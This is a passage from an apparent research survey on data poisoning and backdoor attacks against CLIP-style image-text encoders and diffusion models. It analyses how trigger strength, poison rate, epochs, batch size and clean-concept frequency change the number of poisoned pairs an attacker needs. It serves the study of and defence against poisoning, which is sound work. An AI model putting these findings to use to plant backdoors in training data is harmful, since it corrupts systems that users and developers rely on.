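The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares one feature, the position of **x** along a direction **u**, and multiplies the result by a weight β. Seddik and Seddik compare two ways of training the model to minimise squared error. With frozen features, **u** keeps its random starting direction, which in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to the trigger. The squared term therefore doesn't help the attack, and the model is in effect linear. With learned features, training aligns **u** with the trigger.

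In the frozen case, the model can learn the trigger only through the linear weights. The poisoned examples make up a share *r* of the data and lie α further along **v**. When *r* is small, training therefore gives that direction a weight proportional to *r*α. A triggered test input also lies α further along **v**, so this weight shifts its output by an amount proportional to *r*α².

With learned features, the squared feature has a value of about α² on a poisoned example, and training gives it a weight proportional to *r*α². Its value is again about α² on a triggered test input, so the product of weight and value is proportional to *r*α⁴. With frozen features, the trigger's strength enters the product once through training and once at test time, giving a factor of α², and squaring the feature doubles that exponent.

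For rare poison and a strong trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the attack success rates approach

$$P_{\text{frozen}} = \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{r\alpha^2}{1+r\alpha^2}\right), \qquad P_{\text{learned}} = \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{r\alpha^4}{2+r\alpha^4}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *S* measures how well separated the clean classes are. The paper writes the formulas in terms of the poisoned fraction of the positive class, which is 2*r*. Both rates level off at the same maximum below 100%, and the model with learned features reaches it with a weaker trigger.

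The following requirements are for 50% attack success at *S* = 1.5, a value from the paper's plots that gives a clean accuracy of 93%.

| | Frozen features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger strength needed at a poison rate of 0.01% | 83 | 11 |
| Strength needed if *N* grows 1,000 times and *k* stays fixed | 2,600 | 61 |
| Poison rate needed if the strength stays at 11 | 0.6% | 0.01% |

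When *N* grows 1,000 times and the poison count stays fixed, *r* falls to a thousandth. To keep *r*α² constant, α must rise by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. To keep *r*α⁴ constant, the factor is the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6. The attacker needs a stronger trigger in both cases, but the increase is far smaller with learned features.

If the trigger's strength is fixed, substituting *r* = *k*/*N* gives

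$$k^*_{\text{frozen}} \propto \frac{N}{\alpha^2}, \qquad k^*_{\text{learned}} \propto \frac{N}{\alpha^4}$$

Both counts grow in proportion to *N*, so *a* = 1 for both. At a strength of 11, learned features cut the required count by a factor of almost 60 at every dataset size, which means feature learning lowers *c* without changing the exponent.

Seddik and Seddik go further, presenting their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant poison count in language models and, in their conclusion, as a mechanism for that finding. Their formulas don't support this claim unless the trigger gets stronger as the dataset grows. They also calculate the loss as an average over an infinite population, in which poisoned examples appear only as a fraction, so 300 poisoned examples among 3 million are equivalent to 3,000 among 30 million. A constant count would have to come from the effects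 of training on finite samples, which they leave to future work.

Their experiments don't test dataset size either, because every training set had 10,000 points. They confirmed the two relationships between α and *r* on Gaussian data, some of it with means and variances taken from image datasets. The lowest poison rate was 0.5% of the data, fifty times the 0.01% in the table.

The theory also concerns feature learning rather than encoder size, and even a 5-million-parameter encoder learns features. One could guess that a larger encoder has more features, so one of them is more likely to respond to the trigger. Partial alignment would be enough. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the squared term becomes easier for the attacker to exploit once the feature reaches about 12% of its maximum alignment with the trigger. But Seddik and Seddik's model has only one neuron, so they can't use it to test whether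 more neurons help the attacker.

### Stronger triggers as a substitute for more poison

In the calculation above, the attacker can use the same strong trigger in training and at test time. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fix the test-time trigger and vary only the training trigger. This describes an attacker who can edit images freely before posting them but later must rely on, say, a sticker of limited size on a stop sign. Their theory covers linear classifiers for data with about as many dimensions as training examples.

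They find that attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger, reaches a peak and then falls. For squared error, the average weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction is approximately

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where *A*, *B* and *C* don't depend on α. While α is small, a stronger trigger teaches the classifier to use that direction. Once α is large, the poisoned examples lie so far along it that a small weight is enough to classify them as the attacker wants, and training has no reason to make the weight larger. A small weight then has little effect on the weaker trigger at test time. Flynn and colleagues observed the same peak in a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on two classes of photographs with 5% of the data poisoned.

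The two theories are compatible. In Seddik and Seddik's frozen case, when poison is rare, the weight on the trigger is proportional to *r*α/(1 + *r*α²), which also rises and then falls as α grows. Success keeps increasing in that case only because the trigger at test time gets stronger as well.

For an attacker whose trigger is fixed at test time, this limits how far a stronger training trigger can make up for a lower poison rate. *A* and *C* are both proportional to *r* when poison is rare, so the peak of *h*, which equals *A*/(2√(*BC*)), is proportional to √*r*. If *N* grows 1,000 times while the number of poisoned examples and the other quantities stay the same, the largest weight the attacker can achieve with any training trigger falls by a factor of about 32. In this linear model, keeping the attack equally effective requires a constant poison rate.

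More dimensions per training example don't necessarily help the attacker in this theory, either. They add random variation to the classifier's output, which pulls any attack success rate above 50% back toward 50% if the average weights stay the same. This conflicts with a simple reading of the excess-capacity argument, though a linear classifier, unlike an image encoder, can't learn new features.

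The theories also agree on which triggers work best, despite an error in one paper. Flynn and colleagues prove for squared error that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least, because clean examples counteract the poison least there. Seddik and Seddik write that directions of large variance make the attack easier, but their formula implies the opposite. It measures the trigger relative to the spread of the clean data, so the same absolute change has a larger effect where the spread is small.

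Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the patch, which provides a rough check of these ideas on CLIP itself. With 75 poisoned pairs, a 2 × 2 patch didn't work, a 4 × 4 patch began to, and a 16 × 16 patch did significantly better. Larger patches brought no significant improvement, and at 32 × 32 the effect may have started to decline. Doubling the width of a patch roughly doubles the distance it moves an image in pixel space. If that distance corresponded to α, going from 16 to 32 pixels would have had the same effect as four times as much poison under the *r*α² rule and sixteen times as much under *r*α⁴. Quadrupling the poison to 300 pairs roughly doubled the z-score, so the attack could still have improved, but the larger patch didn't improve it. A wider checkerboard may repeat a pattern that the encoder can already detect. Whatever the reason, an attacker facing a larger dataset can't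 count on making up for dilution with a bigger patch.

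## How epochs and batch size change a poisoned pair's influence

The number of poisoned pairs doesn't show how often the model trains on them. If each update on a poisoned pair counts as one exposure, 300 pairs give 9,000 exposures over 30 epochs but only 300 over a single epoch. Batch size also matters because it affects how far apart the exposures are and how many other pairs each poisoned pair is contrasted with.

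### Exposures, density and gaps

Suppose a training set of *N* pairs contains *k* poisoned ones, and training makes *E* passes through it in random batches of *B*. Then:

- the total number of exposures is *kE*;
- a batch contains *kB*/*N* poisoned pairs on average;
- the mean gap between batches that contain poison is about *N*/(*kB*) steps when poison is rare.

If *k* of the *N* training pairs are poisoned, a batch of *B* pairs contains λ = *kB*/*N* poisoned pairs on average, and the probability that it contains at least one is about 1 − e^(−λ). The mean number of steps from one poisoned batch to the next is the reciprocal of that probability, which is close to 1/λ when λ is small. In the 2021 backdoor experiment λ was 0.10, so a poisoned batch occurred about once every 10 steps.

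Runs on larger datasets vary widely. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) lists a run on LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million pairs, that used batches of 28,000 and processed 1.28 billion pairs, counting repeats, or 3.2 passes on average. *SuperCLIP* (2025) used about 1.3 billion pairs from DataComp in batches of 16,000. The table shows what 300 poisoned pairs would amount to in each run. Its last row is a hypothetical ten-billion-pair run.

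| Run | *N* | *B* | *E* | Exposures | Gap in steps | Pairs seen per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 1,024 | 30 | 9,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 128 | 64 | 19,200 | 78 | 10,000 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 32,768 | 32 | 9,600 | 41 | 1.3 million |
| LAION-400M run | 400 million | 28,000 | 3.2 | 960 | 48 | 1.3 million |
| *SuperCLIP* | 1.3 billion | 16,000 | per epoch | 300 | 270 | 4.3 million |
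| Illustrative run | 10 billion | 32,768 | 4 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 33 million |

OpenAI's CLIP would have given 300 poisoned pairs slightly more exposures than the 2021 experiment did, despite having 133 times as much data. The LAION-400M run has a dataset the same size as CLIP's but would give a tenth as many exposures. These are averages, and a method that samples by cluster may show some pairs more often than others. Some exposures may also lack the trigger, because the LAION-400M run randomly crops each image to between 40% and 100% of its area, which can cut off a patch in the corner.

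The last column is *N*/*k*, which doesn't depend on batch size. With a larger batch, there are fewer steps between exposures, but the model still trains on the same number of other pairs in between.

How a developer extends training to a larger dataset can change the scaling exponent on its own. Suppose for simplicity that an attack needs a fixed number of exposures, *X*. If the developer keeps the number of epochs fixed, the required count is *X*/*E* at every dataset size, so *a* = 0. If the developer instead fixes the total number of pairs seen, *S*, then *E* = *S*/*N* and

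$$k^* = \frac{X}{E} = \frac{X N}{S}$$

which means *a* = 1. With CLIP's budget of 12.8 billion pairs seen, 300 poisoned pairs get 9,600 exposures among 400 million pairs but only 300 among 12.8 billion.

Fixed budgets are common in research. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), for example, trains all its large runs on 819 million pairs seen to keep total compute the same whatever the effective dataset size. The flat curve for 300 poisoned pairs in 2021 was measured at a constant 30 epochs, so it applies to developers who scale training in proportion to their data. It provides little evidence about those who cut the number of passes.

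### The gradient from one poisoned pair

Write $u_i = f(x_i)$ for the image vector of a poisoned pair and $v_j = g(t_j)$ for the text vectors in its batch. As before, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model assigns to text *j* given image *i*. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that it assigns to image *i* given text *j*. Differentiating CLIP's loss with respect to the similarity $s_{ij}$ gives $(p_{ij} + q_{ij})/(2B\tau)$ for a wrong combination and $(p_{ii} + q_{ii} - 2)/(2B\tau)$ for the pair itself. Since $s_{ij}$ is the inner product of $u_i$ and $v_j$, training moves the image vector in the direction

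$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{2B\tau}\left[(2 - p_{ii} - q_{ii})\,v_i - \sum_{j\neq i}(p_{ij}+q_{ij})\,v_j\right]$$

apart from a correction that keeps the vector at length 1. At the start of training every probability is about 1/*B*, so the bracket is roughly twice the difference between the poisoned caption and the average text in the batch.

The factor 1/*B* comes from averaging the loss over the batch. Every clean pair has the same factor, so it doesn't dilute the poisoned pairs relative to the clean ones. Over an epoch, the poisoned pairs supply *k*/*N* of the terms in the gradient, whatever the batch size. With a larger batch, the model takes fewer steps, each of which averages over more pairs.

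The effect of one exposure on the encoder also depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so raising the rate in proportion to *B* cancels the 1/*B* factor. Adam and AdamW divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If random variation among clean pairs dominates that estimate, the typical size falls as 1/√*B*, and so does an exposure's effect. If only poison moves a weight, the 1/*B* factor appears in both the gradient and the estimate, so it cancels.

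| Case | Effect of one exposure when *B* rises from 1,024 to 32,768 |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, same learning rate | 1/32 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate raised 32 times | unchanged |
| Adam, clean pairs dominate the weight | about 1/6 |
| Adam, only poison moves the weight | unchanged |

With the Adam settings of the LAION-400M run, one isolated exposure would move a weight of the last kind by a total of about six times the learning rate, almost regardless of how small the gradient was. Few weights in a real encoder are likely to respond only to the trigger, so most should fall between the last two rows. These are calculations from the update rules, and no poisoning experiment on CLIP has tested them separately. They suggest one reason why Bansal and colleagues, who used AdamW with batches of only 128, needed so little poison.

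### What the extra negatives do

A larger batch also gives the poisoned image more wrong texts to move away from, and this can help the attacker. Suppose the poisoned caption is more similar to the image than every other text by a margin Δ. The model then assigns it the probability

$$p_{ii} = \frac{1}{1+(B-1)e^{-\Delta/\tau}}$$

To reach 50%, the margin must be τ ln(*B* − 1). At a temperature of 0.07, this is 0.49 for a batch of 1,024 and 0.73 for a batch of 32,768. The larger batch therefore pulls on a poisoned pair for longer, bringing the image closer to its caption relative to the other texts. *LeVLJEPA* notes that CLIP-style training generally improves with batch size because the batch supplies the negatives, and false pairs benefit from this mechanism too.

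Some of the extra negatives in a larger batch, however, are true captions of the attacker's target class. If one pair in 10,000 shows basketball, a batch of 1,024 contains 0.1 such pairs on average and a batch of 32,768 contains 3.3. Their captions count as negatives for the poisoned image, so the loss pushes the image's embedding away from them.

This doesn't by itself reverse the attack. Suppose the poisoned caption and *m* true basketball captions all have the same vector. In the image half of the loss, the pull and the pushes add up to a net pull of 1 − *P* toward that vector, where *P* is the total probability of the *m* + 1 basketball captions. The net pull is positive as long as other captions get some of the probability. In the text half, the poisoned image competes with the real basketball photographs for the same captions. It moves toward those captions while it is less similar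 to them than the photographs are, and away once it is more similar. The true pairs thus limit how close a triggered image gets to the basketball captions, but being about as close as a real basketball photograph is enough for zero-shot classification to return "basketball".

Real captions differ, so the image also moves toward the wording of its own caption and away from the wording of others. This matters more when many texts in a batch fit the same image. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) studies chest X-rays, where such compatible texts are common. Ordinary CLIP training on these data first improved and then deteriorated, and large batches made it collapse. Correcting the loss so that it no longer repelled compatible texts largely removed the deterioration and made large batches useful. Captions in a web dataset repeat each other much less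 often, so this effect should be weaker for an attacker's class that is rare than for one that is common.

*β-CLIP* (2025) trains on several captions per image, at different levels of detail. It found that larger batches helped match whole images to texts but tended to hurt matching of fine details, apparently because the extra negatives diluted the signal from the image's own captions. A trigger patch is also a fine detail, but it always appears with captions of the same class, so the result may not transfer.

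Backdoors don't depend on negatives, at least in image-only contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one image. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six backdoor attacks on training methods that included two with negatives and two without. The choice of method had little effect on three of the attacks but a large effect on another.

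### The sigmoid loss

Google's SigLIP models replace the competition within a batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each combination of image and text. The model assigns a match probability $\sigma_{ij} = 1/(1+e^{-(s_{ij}/\tau + b)})$, where *b* is a learned offset, and the image vector moves in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{sig}}}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{B\tau}\left[(1-\sigma_{ii})\,v_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma_{ij}\,v_j\right]$$

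The pull toward the poisoned caption now depends only on that pair, so adding unrelated texts to the batch doesn't raise the margin at which the pull fades. The attacker therefore loses the benefit that larger batches bring under CLIP's loss. The pushes can also add up to more than the pull, because the match probabilities don't have to sum to 1.

If *m* true captions share the poisoned caption's vector, the net pull toward that vector is 1 − (*m* + 1)σ, where σ is the match probability. The pull reaches zero when σ is 1/(*m* + 1), or 25% with three true captions in the batch. Real basketball photographs in that batch have the same limit. The sigmoid loss therefore lowers similarities for the whole class, but it doesn't obviously make a triggered image less similar to the class than a real photograph is. In the radiology experiments, sigmoid training showed the same rise, fall and large-batch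 collapse as CLIP's loss, which suggests that switching losses doesn't remove the conflict with compatible texts.

The poisoning experiments on CLIP used its original loss, so the effect of the sigmoid loss on the number of poisoned pairs required is inferred from the gradients.

### Forgetting between exposures

Training on clean pairs may undo some of what a poisoned pair taught the encoder. Suppose each exposure adds δ to the strength of the attack, and each pair seen afterwards removes a fraction 1/*M* of the current strength. After *E* epochs the strength is about

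$$A = \delta M\,\frac{k}{N}\left(1-e^{-EN/M}\right)$$

If the encoder forgets slowly, so that *M* is much larger than the number of pairs seen, *EN*, then *A* approaches δ*kE* and depends on the total number of poisoned exposures. If it forgets quickly, *A* approaches δ*Mk*/*N* and depends on the poison rate. With the same encoder and the same kind of poison, an attack could therefore need a constant number of poisoned pairs in short training runs and a constant rate in long ones. The model is crude, since it treats every exposure as equally effective and ignores the falling learning rate, but it shows that an experiment would have to measure *M*.

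The available measurements of forgetting come from fine-tuning and differ widely. Yang and colleagues trained CLIP to return pictures of aeroplanes for descriptions of sheep, then fine-tuned it on clean pairs in batches of 128. After 50 steps, or 6,400 pairs, the share of sheep descriptions with an aeroplane among the top ten results had fallen from 94% to 3%.

Bansal and colleagues saw almost no forgetting when they continued ordinary contrastive training of a model with a patch backdoor on 100,000 clean pairs for ten epochs. The backdoor's success rate went from 99.94% to 99.8%.

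The type of poison probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' clean data included pictures of sheep with captions about sheep, which directly contradict the false association. Ordinary photographs don't contain the trigger patch, so training on them should do little to change the encoder's response to the patch. The backdoor had also been trained much more thoroughly, on 1,500 poisoned pairs for 64 epochs, whereas Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on 125 pairs for ten epochs.

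The second result still doesn't show that a backdoor would survive between exposures in a very large run. A backdoor can weaken somewhat while its success rate stays near 100%. Bansal and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.00001 for the clean fine-tuning, a fiftieth of the pretraining rate, so each clean pair could overwrite less of what the encoder had learned. In the illustrative run, the encoder would see 33 million pairs between exposures, at pretraining learning rates and often before it had learned the backdoor.

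### Experiments that varied the schedule

Few studies directly test batch size under poisoning, and the clearest test comes from image-only contrastive learning. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, and trained with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024. The attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials at each size. But even the smallest batches contained about 2.6 poisoned images on average, so the encoder never went long without seeing one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when poisoned images appear 40 or 1,000 steps apart, and ten trials could reveal only a large difference. Learning rate had a more visible effect. At the highest of three rates, the attack succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the encoder also learned poorer features.

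In *PoisonedEncoder*, training for fewer epochs reduced both the attack's success and accuracy on the ordinary task. In CLIP, much of the attack's effect seems to come from early exposures. Targeted poisoning in *ToxicTextCLIP* reached 50% success after two epochs, or only 70 exposures per target image. The word-trigger backdoor used 100 pairs, and after two or three epochs, or 200 to 300 exposures, the intended images ranked first for more than 40% of triggered captions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained CLIP and found their attack effective after one or two epochs, with fluctuations but no steady gain up to ten.

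These are snapshots from longer runs, and a complete two-epoch run would also lower its learning rate sooner. They are still consistent with the gradient, which shrinks for a given pair as the model learns it. If the effect of further exposures falls this quickly, cutting training from 30 epochs to 4 would weaken the attack less than the drop in exposures implies.

More poison can also produce a less effective backdoor under a different training setup. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, the backdoor succeeded 78% of the time in a model trained on 1 million pairs, 150 of them poisoned. Bansal and colleagues got 95% with half as many pairs and a sixth of the poison rate. The first model was also much less accurate on clean images (9.6% compared with about 19%), so it had probably learned less from all its data.

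### Whether repeats can replace distinct pairs

To get 9,000 exposures in the illustrative four-epoch run, an attacker would need 2,250 poisoned pairs, 7.5 times as many as in the 2021 experiment. Since the dataset is about 3,300 times as large, that increase alone would look like a scaling exponent of 0.25. The calculation assumes that repeating a pair is as effective as adding a new one.

The encoder probably learns more from a new pair than from a repeated one. Repetition lets it memorize a particular photograph and its caption, after which that pair changes the encoder less. In a backdoor attack that repeats a few photographs many times, the encoder can also rely on details of those photographs other than the patch. Random cropping varies the repeats somewhat, but it can't add new scenes or captions.

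*PoisonedEncoder* offers some support. Its attack joins a target image to reference images from the attacker's class, using up to four layouts. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 4 to 6 of 10 trials with one layout and in 8 with all four. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, it succeeded in 2 to 4 trials with one layout and in 7 with all four. Using more reference images also raised the success rate until it levelled off, and with few of them some poisoned images were exact duplicates. The individual differences are uncertain because each setting had only ten trials, but they are in the same direction on both datasets.

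If distinct pairs are more effective than repeats, 300 pairs seen four times should help an attacker more than 40 pairs seen 30 times, although both give 1,200 exposures. The attacker would then need fewer than the 2,250 pairs calculated above to offset the shorter schedule, before accounting for any forgetting or any counteracting effect of the additional clean data.

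## When clean examples counteract the poison

Most clean pairs in a web dataset are irrelevant to a given attack. A photograph of a bridge with a caption about a bridge gives the encoder no evidence about whether a checkerboard patch goes with basketball. If clean data weaken an attack only by contradicting it, the number of poisoned pairs should be compared with the number of clean pairs that contradict the false association, not with the size of the whole dataset. The number of contradicting pairs can stay near zero while the dataset grows a thousandfold.

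### Which pairs contradict an attack

Suppose the image encoder is only a matrix, so that $f(x) = Wx$. Training on a clean pair with image *x* changes *W* by $\eta\, g x^{\top}$, where η is the learning rate and *g* is the direction in which the loss moves that image's vector. The vector of any other image *x*′ then moves by

$$\Delta f(x') = \eta\,(x \cdot x')\,g$$

A clean pair therefore affects another image in proportion to $x \cdot x'$, the overlap between the two.

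A trigger adds a pattern *b* to an image and contributes *Wb* to its vector. Clean images that don't contain the pattern have $x \cdot b = 0$, so training on any number of them leaves *Wb* unchanged. Even if one clean image in ten million showed a similar checkerboard, a dataset of 10 billion pairs would contain only about 1,000 such images.

Clean examples counteract the poison far more when the attack targets a particular image. Copies of the same photograph with correct captions overlap with the target almost completely, and photographs of similar dogs overlap with it in part. The number of clean images within a fixed distance of the target grows in proportion to the dataset size *N*. The distance to the nearest one changes more slowly, shrinking as $N^{-1/d}$ if images vary in *d* independent ways. For *d* = 20, a dataset 1,000 times as large brings the nearest image only about 30% closer.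 A larger dataset thus adds many moderately similar images but few nearly identical ones, unless many websites have copied the photograph.

In a real encoder, the overlap is between learned features, which change during training, so the separation is less clean. Ordinary cat pictures strengthen the link between a cat's appearance and captions about cats, and a patch on a cat photograph has to outweigh that link. Carlini and Terzis also trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including any that respond to the trigger. Either effect could help explain why their 75-pair backdoor weakened above 1 million pairs, even though almost no clean images can have contained the patch.

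### Clean examples per concept

The most direct measurement of this competition comes from diffusion models, which, unlike contrastive encoders, generate pictures from text descriptions. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) poisoned such models so that a request for a dog, for example, produced a cat. They argue that these attacks succeed because each concept has few training examples, however large the dataset.

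The counts come from LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million pairs. More than 92% of the nouns in its captions each appear with fewer than 240,000 images (0.04%). "Dog" appears with about 0.1%. Counting related words raises these shares, but more than 92% of concepts stay below 0.2%.

Shan and colleagues then trained a model from scratch on 1 million pairs, in which each of 121 target concepts had 2,260 related clean examples on average. Adding 500 mislabelled pairs made the model generate the wrong thing 77% of the time, according to an automatic classifier, and 1,000 pairs raised this to 92%. About 100 samples optimised for the attack had a comparable effect.

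When Shan and colleagues added more clean examples of a concept, the number of optimised poison samples needed for a 90% attack success rate rose linearly, averaging about 2% of the related clean data, or one poison sample for every 50 clean ones. They attribute this to the variety of real images and captions, whose updates partly cancel each other, while the attacker's samples all produce updates in the same direction.

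This supports the idea that the required number of poisoned examples depends on the number of clean examples of the concept, but it doesn't make the required number constant. If a concept keeps the same share of a growing dataset, its clean examples grow in proportion to *N*, and so does the required poison, at 2% of them. For rare concepts, the required poison is a very small share of the whole dataset, about 0.002% for "dog", but it still scales with *N* with an exponent of 1.

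Shan and colleagues also added 1,000 mislabelled pairs to three large pretrained models while updating them on only 100,000 pairs. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the models had already seen an average of 986,000 examples per concept, over 400 times as many as the model trained from scratch. This looks more like a case where a constant number of poisoned pairs is enough, however much clean data the model has seen. But if a concept made up the same share of the update as of the pretraining data, the update would include only about 160 clean examples of it, so the poison outnumbered them by about six to one.

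The attacks also affected neighbouring concepts, though less so the more distant they were. With 100 poisoned samples, the attack on one of the large models succeeded 85% of the time for the target concept, 76% for its closest neighbours and 22% for more distant ones. For the most distant concepts the rate was 5%, within the error rate of unpoisoned models. Clean pairs about unrelated subjects presumably do as little to counteract the poison.

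### Two concepts in one corpus

A simple formula can combine an attack that meets no opposition with one that does:

$$k^* = k_0 + \rho\, q N$$

Here *k*₀ is the number of poisoned pairs needed to teach the association when nothing contradicts it, *q* is the share of the dataset that does contradict it, and ρ is the number of poisoned pairs needed to offset one contradicting pair. The scaling exponent at a given dataset size is then

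$$a = \frac{\rho q N}{k_0 + \rho q N}$$

which is near 0 while contradicting pairs are few and approaches 1 once they dominate.

In LAION-Aesthetic, "portrait" and related words appear in 3.28% of pairs, and "alien" and related words in 0.012%. An attacker might want to change what an encoder associates with one of these concepts, as Yang and colleagues did when they made descriptions of boats retrieve images of dogs. The table uses ρ = 0.02, from the diffusion experiment, and an assumed *k*₀ of 100. It also includes a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in clean data.

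| Pairs in the dataset | Needed for "portrait" | Needed for "alien" | Needed for the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 4,000 | 114 | 100 |
| 60 million | 39,500 | 244 | 100 |
| 600 million | 394,000 | 1,540 | 100 |
| 6 billion | 3.9 million | 14,500 | 100 |

The attack on "portrait" requires a constant rate of poisoning, and the backdoor requires a constant count. The attack on "alien" shifts from the constant-count pattern to the constant-rate one, with an exponent of about 0.33 between the first two rows and 0.97 between the last two. In an experiment on 6 million pairs or fewer, dataset size would appear to have almost no effect on the "alien" attack, and extrapolating from that result to 6 billion pairs would underestimate the required count more than a hundredfold.

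The numbers are only illustrative, because ρ may differ between contrastive encoders and diffusion models. ρ also depends on the poison. In the diffusion experiment, 500 simple mislabelled pairs were about 22% of the number of clean examples (2,260), and their success rate was lower than the one the 2% figure refers to.

### How unevenly concepts occur

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how often 4,029 concepts appeared in datasets that included Conceptual Captions, YFCC and LAION-400M, counting a pair only if the concept appeared in both the image and the caption. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports a similar shortage in a smaller corpus of 1 million pairs, where more than half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 suitable captions each.

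Concepts that are rare in one dataset tend to be rare in others. Concept frequencies in Conceptual Captions correlated at 0.63 with those in LAION-400M, which is over 100 times as large and was selected differently. The formula's fixed *q* is therefore a reasonable approximation, though individual concepts will deviate.

Some pairs that mention a concept don't reinforce it. Udandarao and colleagues found no shared concept between image and caption in 17% of pairs in Conceptual Captions, 36% in the YFCC subset and 5% in LAION-400M. If such pairs don't counteract the poison, moving from Conceptual Captions to YFCC multiplied the effective clean data by about 3.8 instead of 5. This smaller increase makes it harder to attribute the lower success of targeted poisoning on YFCC to competition from clean data alone.

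Rarity may also help an attacker because an encoder may have learned a rare concept only weakly. In the models that Udandarao and colleagues tested, average accuracy rose by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. On 290 of the rarest concepts, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Shan and colleagues found that rarer concepts were easier to poison.

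However, frequency is a poor guide to how well an encoder has learned any single class. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between class frequency and accuracy in two CLIP models trained on 400 million pairs each, and both did well on some rare classes. This is compatible with the finding of Udandarao and colleagues, because they averaged many concepts of similar frequency, which hides the variation among them. An attacker or defender who knows only how often a class occurs can't be very confident about how firmly the encoder has learned it.

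### Caps on common concepts

Developers can change how many clean examples compete with the poison when they assemble a dataset. OpenAI searched for image-text pairs matching 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, reconstructed this procedure and named the result MetaCLIP. Their pool of 1.6 billion pairs contained 5.6 billion matches, 94.5% of them for 16,000 of the search terms, while 114,000 terms had no match at all.

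For an entry with more matches than the cap *t*, MetaCLIP selects each matching pair with probability *t* divided by the number of matches. A pair enters the dataset if it is selected for any entry it matches, so a caption with both a common and a rare word can still get in through the rare one. Xu and colleagues found that balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.8% to 65.5% at 400 million pairs, so developers have a reason to use it regardless of security.

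Suppose a concept has 2 million matches in the pool. A cap of 20,000 removes about 99% of its clean examples, except those kept because they match other words. If developers kept that cap while the pool grew, the number of clean examples counteracting an attack on the concept would level off. With the values in the table, the number of poisoned pairs the attack requires would also level off, at 100 + 0.02 × 20,000 = 500.

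Those are pairs in the final training set. The sampling also removes poisoned pairs whose captions match the common entry, and doubling the pool halves each such pair's chance of being selected through that entry. The number of poisoned pairs an attacker would have to place online could therefore keep growing even after the number needed in training had stopped growing. The sampling removes no pairs, clean or poisoned, from entries below the cap.

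In practice, the cap has risen. MetaCLIP's dataset of 2.5 billion pairs had a cap of 170,000, which is 8.5 times the original cap for a dataset 6.25 times as large. Common concepts therefore gained clean examples slightly faster than the dataset grew, and the competition between clean examples and the poison didn't level off.

### Memorizing a single pair

Targeted poisoning relies on memorization, because the encoder has to give one photograph a vector that contradicts what it has learned from similar photographs. Carlini and Terzis say their attack works because models overfit their training data, and contrastive models have a larger gap between training and test performance than supervised classifiers do.

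Suppose *k* poisoned pairs and *m* correct pairs all contain the same photograph. The encoder can give that photograph only one vector, which ends up between the two groups of captions, so the attacker needs *k* to be comparable to *m*. If the *m* clean images are only similar to the target, a large enough encoder can fit all the pairs. For example, it can place a target photo of a dog near its poisoned captions about basketball, and photos of other dogs near captions about dogs. The clean images make this harder to learn, but not impossible.

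Fitting one unusual pair takes capacity and repeated passes over the data, so memorization of single pairs should decline as datasets grow if the encoder stays the same size and trains for fewer epochs. A larger encoder could offset the decline. The attack's lower success rate on YFCC than on Conceptual Captions is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence is indirect because Carlini and Terzis recorded whether the attack worked, not how strongly the encoder had memorized each pair. A direct test would be to train encoders with and without a given pair at several dataset sizes and compare the vectors they assign to its image.

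### How much poison the best possible learner could tolerate

In theory, more data should protect a model. For a given test input, let *n* be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learning method can classify that input correctly with a fixed probability. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that, with a training set of *N* samples, no method can tolerate more than a constant multiple of *N*/*n* poisoned samples. The theory assumes an attacker who knows how clean data are distributed and can both add and remove samples.

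The intuition is that if *N*/*n* of the samples are poisoned, a random draw of *n*, the smallest number that would normally suffice, contains about one poisoned sample. Wang and colleagues prove the relationship in several simple settings, including classes with Gaussian distributions, but not in general. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that the relationship may exaggerate the danger from attacks on many test inputs at once, because poison that works on one input may not work on another. Targeted poisoning doesn't face that difficulty.

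If *n* is fixed, the tolerable number of poisoned pairs grows in proportion to *N*. Suppose learning a concept takes 100 examples. If the concept makes up 0.1% of the data, *n* is 100,000, and a dataset of 10 billion pairs could tolerate on the order of 100,000 poisoned pairs. If it makes up 0.001%, *n* is 10 million, and the same dataset could tolerate about 1,000. The bound depends on how many clean examples of each concept the data contains, as did the result of the diffusion experiment.

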